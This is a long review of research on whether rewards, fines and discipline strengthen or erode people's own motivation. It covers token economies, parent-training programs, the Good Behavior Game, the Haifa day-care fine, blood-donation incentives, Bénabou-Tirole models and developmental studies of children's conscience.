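Some token economies have had lasting benefits of another kind. In a randomized trial published in 1977, Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz compared a hospital token economy with two other forms of care for long-term psychiatric patients. More patients from the token ward than from the other two groups left the hospital and managed to live outside it. Patients who learn to dress and hold a conversation can be discharged, whatever their reason for learning, and life outside then offers them rewards that a long-term ward doesn't.

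### Training parents

The main home programs come from Gerald Patterson, who watched families of aggressive children in Oregon in the 1960s and 1970s. He noticed a trap he called coercion. For example, a mother tells her son to turn off the television, he screams, and she gives up. This reinforces his screaming, and he reinforces her giving up by going quiet. Both learn from this, and he screams sooner the next time.

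Behavioral parent training tries to reverse this. A therapist teaches parents to give short, clear instructions, notice good behavior at once, and reward it with praise and often with points or stickers. For serious misbehavior, parents use time-out, a few minutes in a dull place without attention. In one early trial, Patterson and colleagues randomly assigned 19 families to this training or to a comparison group, most of whom found help elsewhere. Observers who visited the homes saw bad behavior fall more among the children whose parents had the training.

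Later programs delivered similar lessons to groups. Incredible Years, which Carolyn Webster-Stratton developed in Seattle, shows parents short films of family life and has them discuss and practice what they see. In 2013, Ankie Menting and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 50 studies of the program. Children's disruptive behavior fell by 0.27 standard deviations on average, and by about 0.50 among children already in treatment for it. Kind and cooperative behavior rose by 0.23. *A Meta-Analysis of the Current State of Evidence of the Incredible Years* (Korest and Carlson, 2021) found that the program's version for teachers has small effects on children, with larger effects on those at higher risk.

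The Australian program Triple P has a larger and more disputed literature. Its developer, Matthew Sanders, and colleagues reported an average short-term benefit to children of 0.47 standard deviations across 101 studies. In a 2012 review, Philip Wilson and colleagues found no convincing evidence of long-term benefit. They also found that most of the trials were small and that people affiliated with Triple P had written 32 of the 33 papers reviewed.

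*Successful implementation of parenting support at preschool* reports on 48 children in Sweden a year after their parents took part in Triple P. Parents' ratings of how often their children misbehaved had fallen by about 12%, from 120 to 106 points, and the number of behaviors they considered a problem had fallen by more than half, from 11.4 to 5.2. Scores for kindness rose from 6.8 to 7.5. It is difficult to tell how much the program contributed, because the 12-month figures have no comparison group and preschoolers change a great deal in a year. The larger fall in the number of behaviors parents considered a problem also suggests that part of the improvement was in the parents' tolerance of misbehavior.

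Parents who have spent weeks on a course know what it was for, which may bias their ratings of their children. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues examined this problem in a 2013 meta-analysis of treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Behavioral programs reduced symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations when the raters were the people closest to the treatment, usually parents, but by only 0.02 when the raters probably didn't know which children had been treated. A follow-up analysis in 2014 found more support for parent training, with conduct problems, such as defiance and aggression, falling by about 0.31 standard deviations on the more independent ratings. So the programs probably do improve how children behave, though by less than many parents report.

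The best long-term evidence comes from London, where Stephen Scott and colleagues followed children from two trials of Incredible Years into adolescence. In one trial, clinics had referred the children for severe antisocial behavior at ages three to seven. Those whose parents received the program later showed fewer antisocial traits than those who received the usual care. In the other trial, the researchers had found the children through screening in the community, and the program made no lasting difference.

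Even the good result doesn't test what happens when rewards stop, because parents can keep giving them after the course ends. A mother who learned to praise her son when he was seven may still be praising him at twelve. If he behaves well throughout, he may have internalized her standards, or he may still be responding to the rewards.

#### Praise, prizes and time-out

Parents in these programs learn many techniques at once, so researchers have tried to work out which parts matter. Jennifer Kaminski and colleagues compared 77 evaluations in 2008. Programs had larger effects if they taught parents to respond consistently, to use time-out and to enjoy positive time with their children, and if parents practiced with their own child during sessions. In 2019, Patty Leijten and colleagues did a similar analysis of more than 150 trials. Praise was the rewarding technique most clearly linked to larger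 effects, and the form of discipline was natural or logical consequences, such as putting away a toy that a child has thrown.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because nobody assigned techniques to programs at random. A program that teaches praise may differ in many other ways from one that doesn't.

Experiments on single techniques suggest that discipline gets children to obey more reliably than praise does. Mark Roberts and colleagues taught some mothers of disobedient preschoolers to use time-out, others to praise obedience and ignore disobedience, and others to do both. Obedience improved only in the groups that used time-out. Daniela Owen and colleagues reviewed 41 studies in 2012 and found that reprimands reliably increased compliance, while the results for praise were mixed. The researchers mostly measured compliance within minutes, when a reprimand would be expected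 to work best. Praise may work slowly, by making children more willing to please their parents.

Many families use sticker charts, but researchers have rarely tested the charts apart from the praise and attention that come with them.

### The Good Behavior Game

Whole-class programs such as the Good Behavior Game reward groups. In this game, first tried in a Kansas classroom in 1969, a teacher splits the class into teams and gives a team a mark on the board whenever a member breaks a rule. Every team that stays under a set number of marks wins a small prize or privilege, so children have a reason to restrain their teammates as well as themselves.

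Sheppard Kellam and colleagues began the best-known trial of the Good Behavior Game in Baltimore in 1985. It involved 41 first-grade classrooms in 19 schools, and a handful of the classrooms played the game for two years. The researchers built fading into the game. At first the teacher announced each game and gave prizes immediately. Later, games began without warning and prizes came at the end of the day or week, so that children would have to behave well without knowing whether a game was under way.

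The researchers followed up with the pupils at ages 19 to 21. About 19% of the men who had played the game had ever had a drug use disorder, compared with 38% of the men from ordinary classrooms. The difference was greatest among men who had been the most aggressive in first grade. Women showed little benefit.

Unlike parent training, the game had ended more than a decade earlier, so nobody was still awarding points. But the boys need not have carried a value through those years. A calmer first grade can help a boy learn to read on time, earn a better reputation with teachers and make friends who cause less trouble, and each of these makes the next few years easier.

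The results also come from few classrooms and small numbers of very aggressive boys. The benefits were smaller when the next year's first-graders played the game and their teachers had less support.

In a much larger trial in England, Neil Humphrey and colleagues assigned 77 primary schools, with 3,084 pupils, to play the game for two years or carry on as usual. The game did not improve reading, concentration, disruptive behavior or kindness to others. There were tentative signs that it helped boys at risk of conduct problems, which would fit the Baltimore results. But many schools played less often than they were supposed to, and some gave up. The comparison schools also had their own ways of keeping order, which may have been better than those used in Baltimore in 1985.

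Fading is unusual here too. *The Effect of Schedule Thinning on Student Behavior* notes that researchers who study the game, or a version in which teams earn points for good behavior, often keep it at full strength until the study ends. In one exception, a related program, the teacher first awarded points every minute or two, then stretched the interval to three to five minutes.

### Paying pupils to read, study and eat vegetables

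Economists have tested simpler offers on a larger scale. In 2011, Roland Fryer reported on randomized trials in more than 200 schools in three American cities.

| City | Pupils | What earned money | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Second grade | Reading a book and passing a short quiz on it | $2 a book |
| New York | Fourth and seventh grade | Scores on regular tests | Up to $25 or $50 a test |
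| Chicago | Ninth grade | Grades in core subjects | $50 for an A, $35 for a B, $20 for a C |

The payments had no statistically significant effect on overall achievement in any of the cities, although Fryer could not rule out gains large enough to be worth the money. The clearest benefit was in Dallas, among children who took their tests in English. Fryer suggested that pupils know how to earn $2 by reading a book but may not know how to raise a grade from a C to an A.

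Fryer also gave pupils questionnaires based on the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, which comes from Deci and Ryan's school of research. The payments did not significantly reduce pupils' interest in schoolwork. That is reassuring, but laboratory studies have found the least harm from promised rewards when they measured interest by questionnaire, and no one covertly observed whether the Dallas children chose to read during a free period.

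George Loewenstein, Joseph Price and Kevin Volpp observed what about 8,000 pupils at 40 elementary schools chose to eat at lunch. For three or five weeks, children received a token worth 25 cents each day they ate a serving of fruit or vegetables at lunch. Before the offer, 39% of children ate a serving on a typical day, and the tokens roughly doubled that share. Two months after the rewards ended, the share was still about 47% in the three-week schools and 56% in the five-week schools, which was 21% and 44% above the starting level.

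A simple version of overjustification would predict the opposite, that longer payment does more damage. The children may have formed a habit, or come to like the food after tasting it often enough. They may also have copied one another, since they eat lunch together. And a school's average can rise even if a few children who already loved apples come to like them slightly less.

Lucy Cooke and colleagues measured liking and eating separately in a 2011 experiment with more than 400 children aged four to six. For 12 days, the children tasted a vegetable they disliked. Some got a sticker for tasting it, some got praise and some got neither. All three groups came to like the vegetable more, so the stickers did not cancel the benefit of tasting it. Three months later, the children who had received stickers or praise were still eating more of it than children who had not taken part. This fits the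 reward-learning account, in which a sticker gets a reluctant child to taste the vegetable and the child comes to like it through tasting.

### Kohn's case against rewards, and the reply

Alfie Kohn's *Punished by Rewards* (1993) is the most widely read attack on such programs. Kohn accepts that rewards produce compliance while they last, but argues that they achieve little else. He sees rewards and punishments as two forms of the same control, and says that a child who expects a prize and doesn't get it feels punished. He also argues that rewards let adults avoid asking why a child is misbehaving, or whether the work they have set is worth doing. He cites the overjustification experiments to argue that prizes destroy whatever interest the child had.

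Behavior analysts reply that those experiments studied the wrong children, ones who already liked the activity. A boy who enters a token program because he never does his arithmetic has no interest in it for the tokens to reduce, and he is unlikely to become interested until he does some. Laboratory results on dull tasks and the experiments with vegetables support this reply.

The reply is weaker for programs that cover a whole class, because they also reward children who were already behaving well. Two relevant studies disagree. Greene, Sternberg and Lepper rewarded schoolchildren for spending time on particular mathematical games over several weeks. When the rewards ended, some of the rewarded groups spent less time on those games than children who had never been rewarded for choosing them. K. Angeleque Akin-Little and Steven Little gave tokens for following classroom rules to pupils who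 already mostly followed them, and found no such drop afterward. Their study was small, but rule-following is closer than mathematical games to what most teachers reward, and few children do it for fun.

Behavior analysts have also made part of Kohn's complaint. In 1972, Richard Winett and Robin Winkler examined what classroom programs were rewarding and summarized it as "be still, be quiet, be docile". K. Daniel O'Leary objected that many programs rewarded academic work as well. Of the 24 more recent token studies, though, 22 targeted classroom behavior and only two targeted academic skills.

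A teacher with 30 pupils has good reason to want quiet, but a boy can stop shouting out without coming to believe that other people deserve to be heard. Even a lasting improvement in his behavior wouldn't show whether he believed it. Most of these studies measured children's behavior in front of the adults who were rewarding it, or relied on those adults' reports. Very few tested what children did when they thought nobody would find out.

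Patterson's group ran into this problem with children who stole. A parent can see a tantrum and respond to it, but theft is usually over before anyone notices. When the group later checked court records, it found that the children whose parents had reported stealing had got into far more trouble with the law than those who had come to the clinic only for aggression. Points work poorly against stealing because a mother who tries to reward her son for each day without stealing is rewarding him for each day she didn't catch him.

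## Payments and fines in economic experiments

Economists came to this question through blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many sold their blood. He argued that giving blood to strangers was morally better than selling it, and that countries that paid for blood got worse blood at a higher cost. A person who needs the money has a reason to hide an infection or a drug habit. Titmuss also thought that paid systems wasted more blood.

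Later writers, including Mellström and Johannesson in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, often credit Titmuss with the further claim that payment reduces the amount of blood people give. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, say he never predicted a fall in quantity. He did cite a survey from the Soviet Union, where donors already received incentives. Only 72% said they would keep giving if the payments stopped, and only half said they would give as often. The survey can't show whether payment had made these donors less willing or had attracted less willing people in the first place.

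Economists now use the term motivation crowding when an incentive weakens a person's other motives (crowding out) or strengthens them (crowding in). A payment can therefore attract people and also change their other reasons for acting. Researchers usually observe only the net effect, which is zero if a payment attracts ten new donors and puts off ten existing ones.

Economists also tend to measure behavior while an incentive is in force, whereas in the marker and puzzle experiments, psychologists measured it after the reward had ended. How people behave during an incentive is therefore weak evidence of how they behave afterward, and vice versa.

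### A fine for collecting children late

The most famous experiment on crowding out took place at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents had not arrived. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six centers chosen at random announced that parents who came more than ten minutes late would pay a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child with their monthly bill. Twelve weeks later, the centers canceled the fine. The table shows the average number of late pickups per center each week.

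| Centers | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall in the four weeks after it ended. A center with 34 children has about 170 pickups a week, so roughly nine in ten were still on time at the end.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In the first, parents are selfish but unsure what the owner will do if they are late. Their contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once the owner introduced the fine, parents could infer that she would do nothing worse, and they still believed this after she withdrew it.

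The second explanation involves social norms. Before the fine, parents may have thought of the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Once there was a fine, they thought of it as a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. This doesn't explain why parents kept coming late after the fine was removed, when the teacher was again doing them a favor. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

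Under the first explanation, the parents may have cared about the teachers as much as before and changed only their estimate of the penalty. Under the second, they stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on someone, which is closer to losing a standard.

The fine was also small. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Parents who felt they had paid for the service had not paid the teachers who provided it, because the money went to the owner and the teachers got nothing extra for staying late.

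### Doubts about the day-care result

The Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein did not believe the experiment could have been carried out as described. A 2005 post on Econlib quotes his complaints that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini responded by running the experiment again. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), an unpublished report, they followed individual families at ten centers for 18 weeks. The centers' managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Lateness again rose in the six centers with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. It increased most among families who had often been late at the start. If the fine had mainly relieved conscientious parents of guilt, one might expect a bigger change among the punctual families, though some of them may have had no reason to come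 late.

The weekly counts from the first experiment are public in R Documentation's *daycare_fines*. They show, without any statistical model, that late pickups rose more in each of the six centers with a fine than in any of the four without. If the fine had made no difference, random assignment would have produced such a clean split only once in 210 times. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but this calculation can't correct for bad records, and Gneezy and Rustichini left out two other centers whose records were incomplete.

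No other team appears to have repeated the full experiment in real day-care centers. In an online survey describing the situation, people said they would be late less often under a fine and as often as before once it ended. That is some evidence against the Haifa result, but people may be bad at predicting how they would respond to a fine. They do seem to be bad at predicting how others respond to small payments.

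### Small payments for test answers and charity work

The evidence for this comes from *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998). In one experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa each received 60 shekels for taking a 50-question test, and three of the four groups also earned money for every correct answer. In another, 90 pairs of high-school students went door to door collecting for charity. All of them heard a talk about the importance of the work, and the researchers promised some pairs a share of what they collected.

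| Task | No extra pay | Small pay | Larger pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the test | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekel each) | 34.7 (1 shekel each); 34.1 (3 shekels each) |
| Shekels collected per pair | 239 | 154 (1% of takings) | 219 (10% of takings) |

Small payments made performance worse in both experiments, and larger ones restored or improved it. But the two drops were significant only at the 10% level, and they came largely from people who hardly tried. On the test, 11 of the 40 students on the lowest rate got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 who earned nothing extra. Nine of the 30 pairs offered 1% collected no money at all, compared with three of the 30 unpaid pairs. When the students who scored below 16 are excluded, the gap on the test shrinks, with an average of 33.1 correct answers for those who earned nothing extra and 30.7 for those on the lowest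 rate. Perhaps some people found the tiny payment insulting and stopped trying.

The researchers also asked 53 other students to act as employers. Each would earn 1 shekel for every question a partner answered correctly, and could give the partner a tenth of it. Forty-six of them (87%) chose to pay this incentive, which tended to lower their own earnings.

Nobody measured whether the high-school students cared less about the charity afterward. Gneezy and Rustichini say they were testing the effect of money on present performance.

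### Compensation for a nuclear waste site

In the 1990s, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) gives the results of two surveys. In one, of 305 residents, 50.8% were willing to accept the site without compensation, but 24.6% were willing when the question included compensation. In the other, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer, which ran to thousands of dollars per person, made no difference.

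So offering more money did not work here, at least within the range the researchers tried. One interpretation is that residents had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty, and the money turned the request into a deal they disliked. They may also have been bargaining, or reluctant to look as if they could be bought. Residents might also take a generous offer as a sign that the site is dangerous, although few said they did.

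These were survey answers, and respondents gave up no money by saying no. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues got a more favorable result for incentives in a 2022 randomized choice experiment. The prospect of a waste site nearby made people less willing to accept nuclear power, and the researchers concluded that economic incentives could reduce this wish to have the electricity without the waste. Their question differed from the Swiss one, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the Swiss result is clearly not a general law about nuclear waste.

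### Paying people to give blood

Mellström and Johannesson ran what they describe as the first real test of crowding out in blood donation. Their subjects were 262 students in Gothenburg, Sweden, none of them current donors. After a talk by a nurse, the researchers divided the students at random among three rooms and invited them to take the health examination that new donors must pass. They offered one group nothing, another 50 kronor (about $7), and the third a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity. The table shows the percentage of each group that agreed to take the examination.

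| Students | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, with charity option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | About a third | About a third | About a third |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. The drop among women was significant, but the researchers had not planned to compare women with men, and each room had only about 50 women. After they adjusted for the students' field of study, the drop was no longer significant by the usual standard. The experiment measured willingness to take an examination rather than donation itself, since nobody gave blood until later.

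Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that people gave more blood when the drives offered rewards, particularly more valuable ones, without any increase in the share of ineligible donors. But many of the additional donors came from neighboring drives that offered no rewards, so the total blood supply rose by less than the increase at the drives with rewards.

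In a field experiment published in 2014, researchers offered previous blood donors gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. More people gave blood when they knew about a card, and larger cards attracted more donors. Some donors changed where or when they gave, but the offers had no long-term effect on donation. Of the research on blood donation, this result is the closest to the psychologists' experiments, because it covers a period after the reward had ended. Donors did not give less in that period than they had before the offers, although a crowding-out theorist might have expected them to.

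The trials differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. The Swedish students were new to donation and were offered cash, while the American donors had given before and were offered gift cards. Niza and colleagues describe a survey in an Italian town where donors said they would stop giving if offered 10 euros in cash, but not if offered a voucher of the same value.

Niza and colleagues also pooled five experiments, including the Swedish one and an earlier version of the gift-card data. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with an incentive as without (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63). They conclude that incentives had no impact, but the interval also allows for a slight fall in donations or a substantial rise. The drop among women didn't appear in the larger studies. In one experiment, a lottery ticket increased donations among people who had seldom given and made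 no difference to frequent donors. This resembles the pattern in children, where rewards seem most useful for the reluctant, although here the reward didn't visibly discourage the willing.

### What a person can learn from an offer

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have proposed two formal explanations of crowding out. The first, in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), concerns a principal who wants something done and an agent who decides whether to do it. The principal knows something that the agent does not, such as how unpleasant the task is or how good the agent is likely to be at it. In a simplified version, the agent does the task if

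θ × (V + b) ≥ c

Here θ (theta) is the agent's estimate of her chance of success, V is how much she values success in itself, b is the bonus for success, and c is how burdensome she expects the effort to be.

Suppose V is 10, θ is 0.6 and c is 5. With no bonus, the left side is 6, so she does the task. Then the principal offers her a bonus of 4. She reasons that people seldom offer bonuses for pleasant jobs and raises her estimate of c to 8. The left side is now 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so she still does the task. If the bonus is gone the following week, the left side returns to 6, but her estimate of c is still 8, so she refuses.

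She may instead suspect that the principal doubts her ability. If her estimate of θ falls to 0.4 while c stays at 5, working is worth 5.6 to her with the bonus and 4 without it, so she works for the bonus and stops when it is removed. Conversely, a principal who offers no bonus can show trust in the agent, because someone who expected her to fail or shirk would have offered one.

The agent values success at 10 throughout, so this overjustification comes entirely from what the agent infers about the task or the principal. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) apply the idea to the test in Haifa, where an offer of money might have made students suspect that the questions were hard or boring, or that they were not very able. But a sensible principal wouldn't offer a bonus that makes the agent refuse immediately. The model therefore explains a drop after the payments end more easily than a drop while they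 continue, unless principals misjudge their agents, as most of the student employers did.

### When payment makes generosity harder to recognize

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), start from the fact that people like to be thought generous. If nobody gets paid, a donor's friends can assume that she gave out of generosity. If donors get paid, she may have done it for the money. Bénabou and Tirole apply the same reasoning to self-respect, since a person can also be unsure of her own motives. In simplified form, a person's payoff is

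U = a × (v_a + v_y × y − c) + x × E(v_a | a, y)

The symbols have these meanings:

- **U** is the payoff, and the person picks whichever choice makes it larger.
- **a** is 1 if she gives and 0 if she doesn't.
- **v_a** is how much she values giving for its own sake.
- **v_y** is how much she values each unit of money.
- **y** is the payment for giving.
- **c** is the cost to her in time and discomfort.
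- **x** is how much she cares about looking generous, which includes how many people will see what she does.
- **E(v_a | a, y)** is observers' best guess at her v_a, given her choice and the payment.

The full model also includes a wish not to look greedy, which this version leaves out.

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, c is 8 and x is 0.5. Observers can see who gives and know the average generosity of donors and of non-donors.

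| Group | People | v_a | v_y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Moderate | 40 | 6 | 1 |
| Money-minded | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Afraid of needles (never give) | 20 | 4 | 1 |

**With no payment**, the devoted and moderate people give, so the town has 50 donors. Their average v_a is 6.8, and the average for everyone else is 1.6. Giving therefore improves a person's image by 5.2 points, which is worth 2.6 to her. A moderate person gains only 6 − 8 + 2.6 = 0.6 by giving.

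**A payment of 1** is worth 10 to each of the money-minded people, so they start giving. If the moderate people continued, donors would average 4.25 and non-donors 4, and the improvement in image would be worth only about 0.1. A moderate person would get 6 + 1 − 8 + 0.1 = −0.9 from giving, so the moderate people stop. Donors then look less generous on average than non-donors, which gives the moderate people even less reason to return. The devoted and money-minded people still find giving worthwhile, so the town has 40 donors.

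With a payment of 5, a moderate person gains 6 + 5 − 8 = 3 from giving, which more than outweighs any damage to her reputation. Everyone gives except the people who are afraid of needles, so the town has 80 donors.

The town loses ten donors when it offers a small payment and gains 30 when it offers a large one, although v_a does not change for anyone. A fall in generous behavior therefore does not by itself show that people have become less generous.

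The model also predicts that payment does less harm when nobody is watching. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this in 2009 by having people press keys to earn money for charity. Paying participants as well made them work harder in private, but not when others would learn how much they had done.

The Swedish result for women fits too. A student who gives her 50 kronor to a cancer charity shows that she didn't agree to the examination for the money, and 20 of the 26 women who agreed in that group gave it away. Students who refused left the room while the others stayed to fill in a health form, so their classmates could see who had agreed. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the women cared more about social esteem than the men did. That is possible, but nobody measured it, and the difference between the sexes may have been due to chance.

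### Thank-you gifts that put donors off

In 2017, Matthew Chao reported a field experiment in which a nonprofit organization mailed appeals with or without the offer of a gift, such as a mug or tote bag. Fewer people donated when the letter offered a gift, and the drop was mainly among people who had given larger amounts the year before. Chao's explanation is that the offer draws readers' attention to whether the gift is worth the money and away from why they supported the cause.

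Chao also ran an online experiment, in which a gift reduced donations only when it was visually prominent. In a study published in 2024, Felix Holzmeister and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Chao's was among the 14 that replicated. Across all 26, the effects averaged less than half their original size. The replication makes Chao's account of attention more credible, but it did not include the mail campaign.

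The attention account also does not imply a change in values. If a donor would give again as soon as the mug was out of sight, the mug has distracted her, and she still supports the cause as much as before.

### Crowding in

A fine had the opposite result in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began charging parents for late pickups in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin's *La construction d'une sanction* (2014) reports that late pickups at the town's 32 after-school centers fell from about 159 a month to 96.

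The town handled lateness differently from the Haifa centers. It consulted parents first and included some of them in a working group. It justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff, and hardly mentioned the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents therefore could not conclude that a small payment was the worst that could happen, or that it entitled them to be late.

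Deschamps and Pénin think this design probably prevented crowding out and may even have strengthened parents' sense of duty. But a larger penalty alone can reduce lateness. The town also introduced all its measures together, and the study compares one year with the next, with no other towns as controls. The results show that a fine for lateness can work, but they don't show whether any crowding in took place.

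A laboratory experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, published in 2006, comes closer to showing crowding in. Participants could contribute to a common pool or keep their money. The researchers introduced a fine for keeping it, but one so low that a selfish person would still have contributed nothing. The fine had little effect when the researchers imposed it, but contributions rose considerably when a group voted for it. The size of the fine can't explain the increase, since it was the same in both cases. The groups that voted for the fine may have been more cooperative to begin with, but the vote also led members to expect more from one another, and people tended to contribute if they thought others would.

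### Changed situations and changed preferences

In a 2012 review with Sandra Polanía-Reyes, the economist Samuel Bowles distinguishes two ways in which an incentive can affect a person's preferences. First, the incentive can be part of the situation, and people take it as a cue to how they should behave there. A woman may haggle over the price of a car in the morning and cook for her friends in the evening without expecting payment. Her preferences are the same all day, but different situations call on different ones. Second, living with an incentive can change which preferences a person acquires, as when children grow up in a community where neighbors pay one another for every favor. The children would keep those preferences after the payments stopped and take them into new situations.

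Almost all the evidence here concerns the first kind of effect. The test in Haifa, the charity collection, the Swiss surveys, the Swedish examination and Chao's gifts all measured people's responses while the offer was in place. Any of these people might have returned to their usual behavior the next day.

A few studies continued after the incentive had ended, and their results differ. The American donors went back to giving about as often as they had before the gift cards. Stephan Meier studied students at the University of Zurich, who could contribute to two charitable funds each semester. An offer to match their contributions increased giving while it lasted, but afterward the same students gave less than they had before the offer, and the drop outweighed the gain. They may have come to care less about the funds, felt that they had done their share, or decided to wait for the next matching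 offer, much as the toddlers who had received cubes may have been waiting for another.

The Haifa parents kept arriving late for at least four weeks after the fine ended. Either a lasting change in preferences or having learned that the owner was lenient could explain this, and a month is a short time in which to acquire or lose a value. Testing whether the parents had come to care less about the teachers would have required observing them where no fine had ever applied, for example when a teacher asked for volunteers to help clean up after a party.

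## Long-term studies of parental discipline and conscience

To find out whether someone cares about a standard, researchers need time and a setting without incentives. Developmental psychologists have come closest by following families. They watch how a parent disciplines a toddler, return months or years later, and see what the child does when the parent leaves the room. These studies cover the years in which children start to acquire values, and the discipline comes from someone the child loves and depends on. Few involve stickers or money, but parents also reward children with affection, which would be difficult, and probably cruel, to ration in an experiment.

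### Force, affection and explanation

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman divided discipline into three kinds, which most parents mix. Suppose the girl snatches a truck from a boy. Her mother could respond with:

- **Power assertion:** she takes the truck away, threatens the girl or smacks her.
- **Love withdrawal:** she turns her back, or says she doesn't want to be near a girl who snatches.
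- **Induction:** she points out the effect on someone else, as in "He's crying because he was still playing with it."

Hoffman thought a parent usually needs some pressure to make a child stop and listen. If the pressure is too strong, the girl becomes frightened or angry and thinks mainly about herself. If it is about right, she notices the boy's tears, feels sorry for him and realizes she caused them. After many such episodes, she remembers that snatching hurts people but forgets who told her, so the idea comes to feel like her own. Lepper's minimal sufficiency principle also calls for just enough pressure, but it leaves the child to find her own reason for obeying, while in Hoffman's account the mother gives her one.

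In 1967, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared the discipline that seventh-graders received with several measures of moral development, such as guilt and consideration for others. In middle-class families, children generally did better if their parents used more induction and less power assertion. In working-class families, they found few clear links.

Experiments provide stronger evidence that explanation helps. In 1969, Ross Parke sounded a buzzer when young boys reached for attractive toys. Boys who had also heard a reason for leaving the toys alone touched them less after he left the room, and the buzzer's loudness made less difference to them. In 1983, Leon Kuczynski gave children different reasons to keep working at a dull task. They worked better in his absence if he had explained how disobeying would affect someone else rather than themselves.

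Love withdrawal has a more mixed record. Assor, Roth and Deci (2004), in *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*, report that Hoffman reviewed the evidence in 1970 and found no consistent relation between love withdrawal and moral behavior. He also concluded that children disciplined this way tended to follow rules rigidly. In a 1982 study of very young children, love withdrawal was associated with both obeying the parent and avoiding her.

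### Understanding the message and accepting it

Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that no method of discipline works the same way for every child and every offense. In their account, a child must first perceive a parent's message accurately and then accept it in order to internalize it.

Whether a child accurately perceives a parent's message depends on how clear and consistent the parent is, and on whether the child is paying attention and is old enough to understand. A sticker given for sharing can fail at this step if the teacher wants a girl to think about what other children want, but she learns to share when the teacher is looking.

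Whether a child accepts a parent's message depends on more than understanding it, including whether she thinks the parent's response is fair, wants to please the parent, and feels she reached the conclusion herself. A teenager may know his father's views on hard work well enough to recite them and still reject them all, in which case a clearer explanation will not help.

*Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* (Herbert, Kim and Kochanska, 2025) reports results that fit the second step. In about 100 families, observers recorded how forcefully parents controlled their children at age four and a half. At eight, the children said how much they could trust and rely on each parent. At 10 and 12, the researchers assessed the children's acceptance of adult values, their kindness and their responsiveness to their parents. Forceful control predicted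 worse outcomes only among children who had a less positive view of the parent. A second study, of 200 families, found a similar pattern for mothers.

Children who trust a parent may see firmness as well meant. But the children in the first study gave their opinions more than three years after observers saw the discipline, so the discipline itself may have led some of them to think badly of a parent.

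### Willing and grudging obedience

*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) followed 108 children in Iowa, with observations at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. By the last visit, 101 remained. In a laboratory partly furnished as a living room, each mother had to get her child to do the dull job of putting away a floor full of toys. She also had to keep the child from touching some very attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach.

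The researchers distinguished two ways of obeying. In committed compliance, the child adopts the mother's request as her own. She moves from one pile of toys to the next without reminders, or looks at the shelf, says "no-no toys" and turns away. In situational compliance, the child cooperates halfheartedly and needs prompting. She stops touching a forbidden toy when her mother intervenes, but is soon hovering by the shelf again.

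The mother then went into the next room. At 33 and 45 months, the child had five minutes to finish tidying alone. At every age, the child also spent eight minutes with the forbidden toys and a boring sorting task. After the first minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the toys for a minute and left.

The table shows how well each kind of obedience predicted children's conduct when alone. The figures are based on averages across the visits, with the other factors held constant. A figure of 0.37 means that children who scored one standard deviation higher on that kind of obedience scored, on average, 0.37 standard deviations higher on the measure of that conduct.

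| Behavior with the mother | Tidying alone | Leaving the toys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Committed compliance, tidying | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Committed compliance, forbidden toys | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Situational compliance, tidying | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Situational compliance, forbidden toys | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Mother's use of force | −0.02 | −0.09 |

Only the values 0.37, 0.26 and −0.24 were statistically significant. Children who obeyed willingly also tended to follow the same rule when alone. Children who obeyed grudgingly were no better than others at following the rule alone, and with the forbidden toys they were worse. Mothers who used more force tended to have children who obeyed less willingly, but force did not predict how children behaved when alone once the researchers accounted for the children's compliance.

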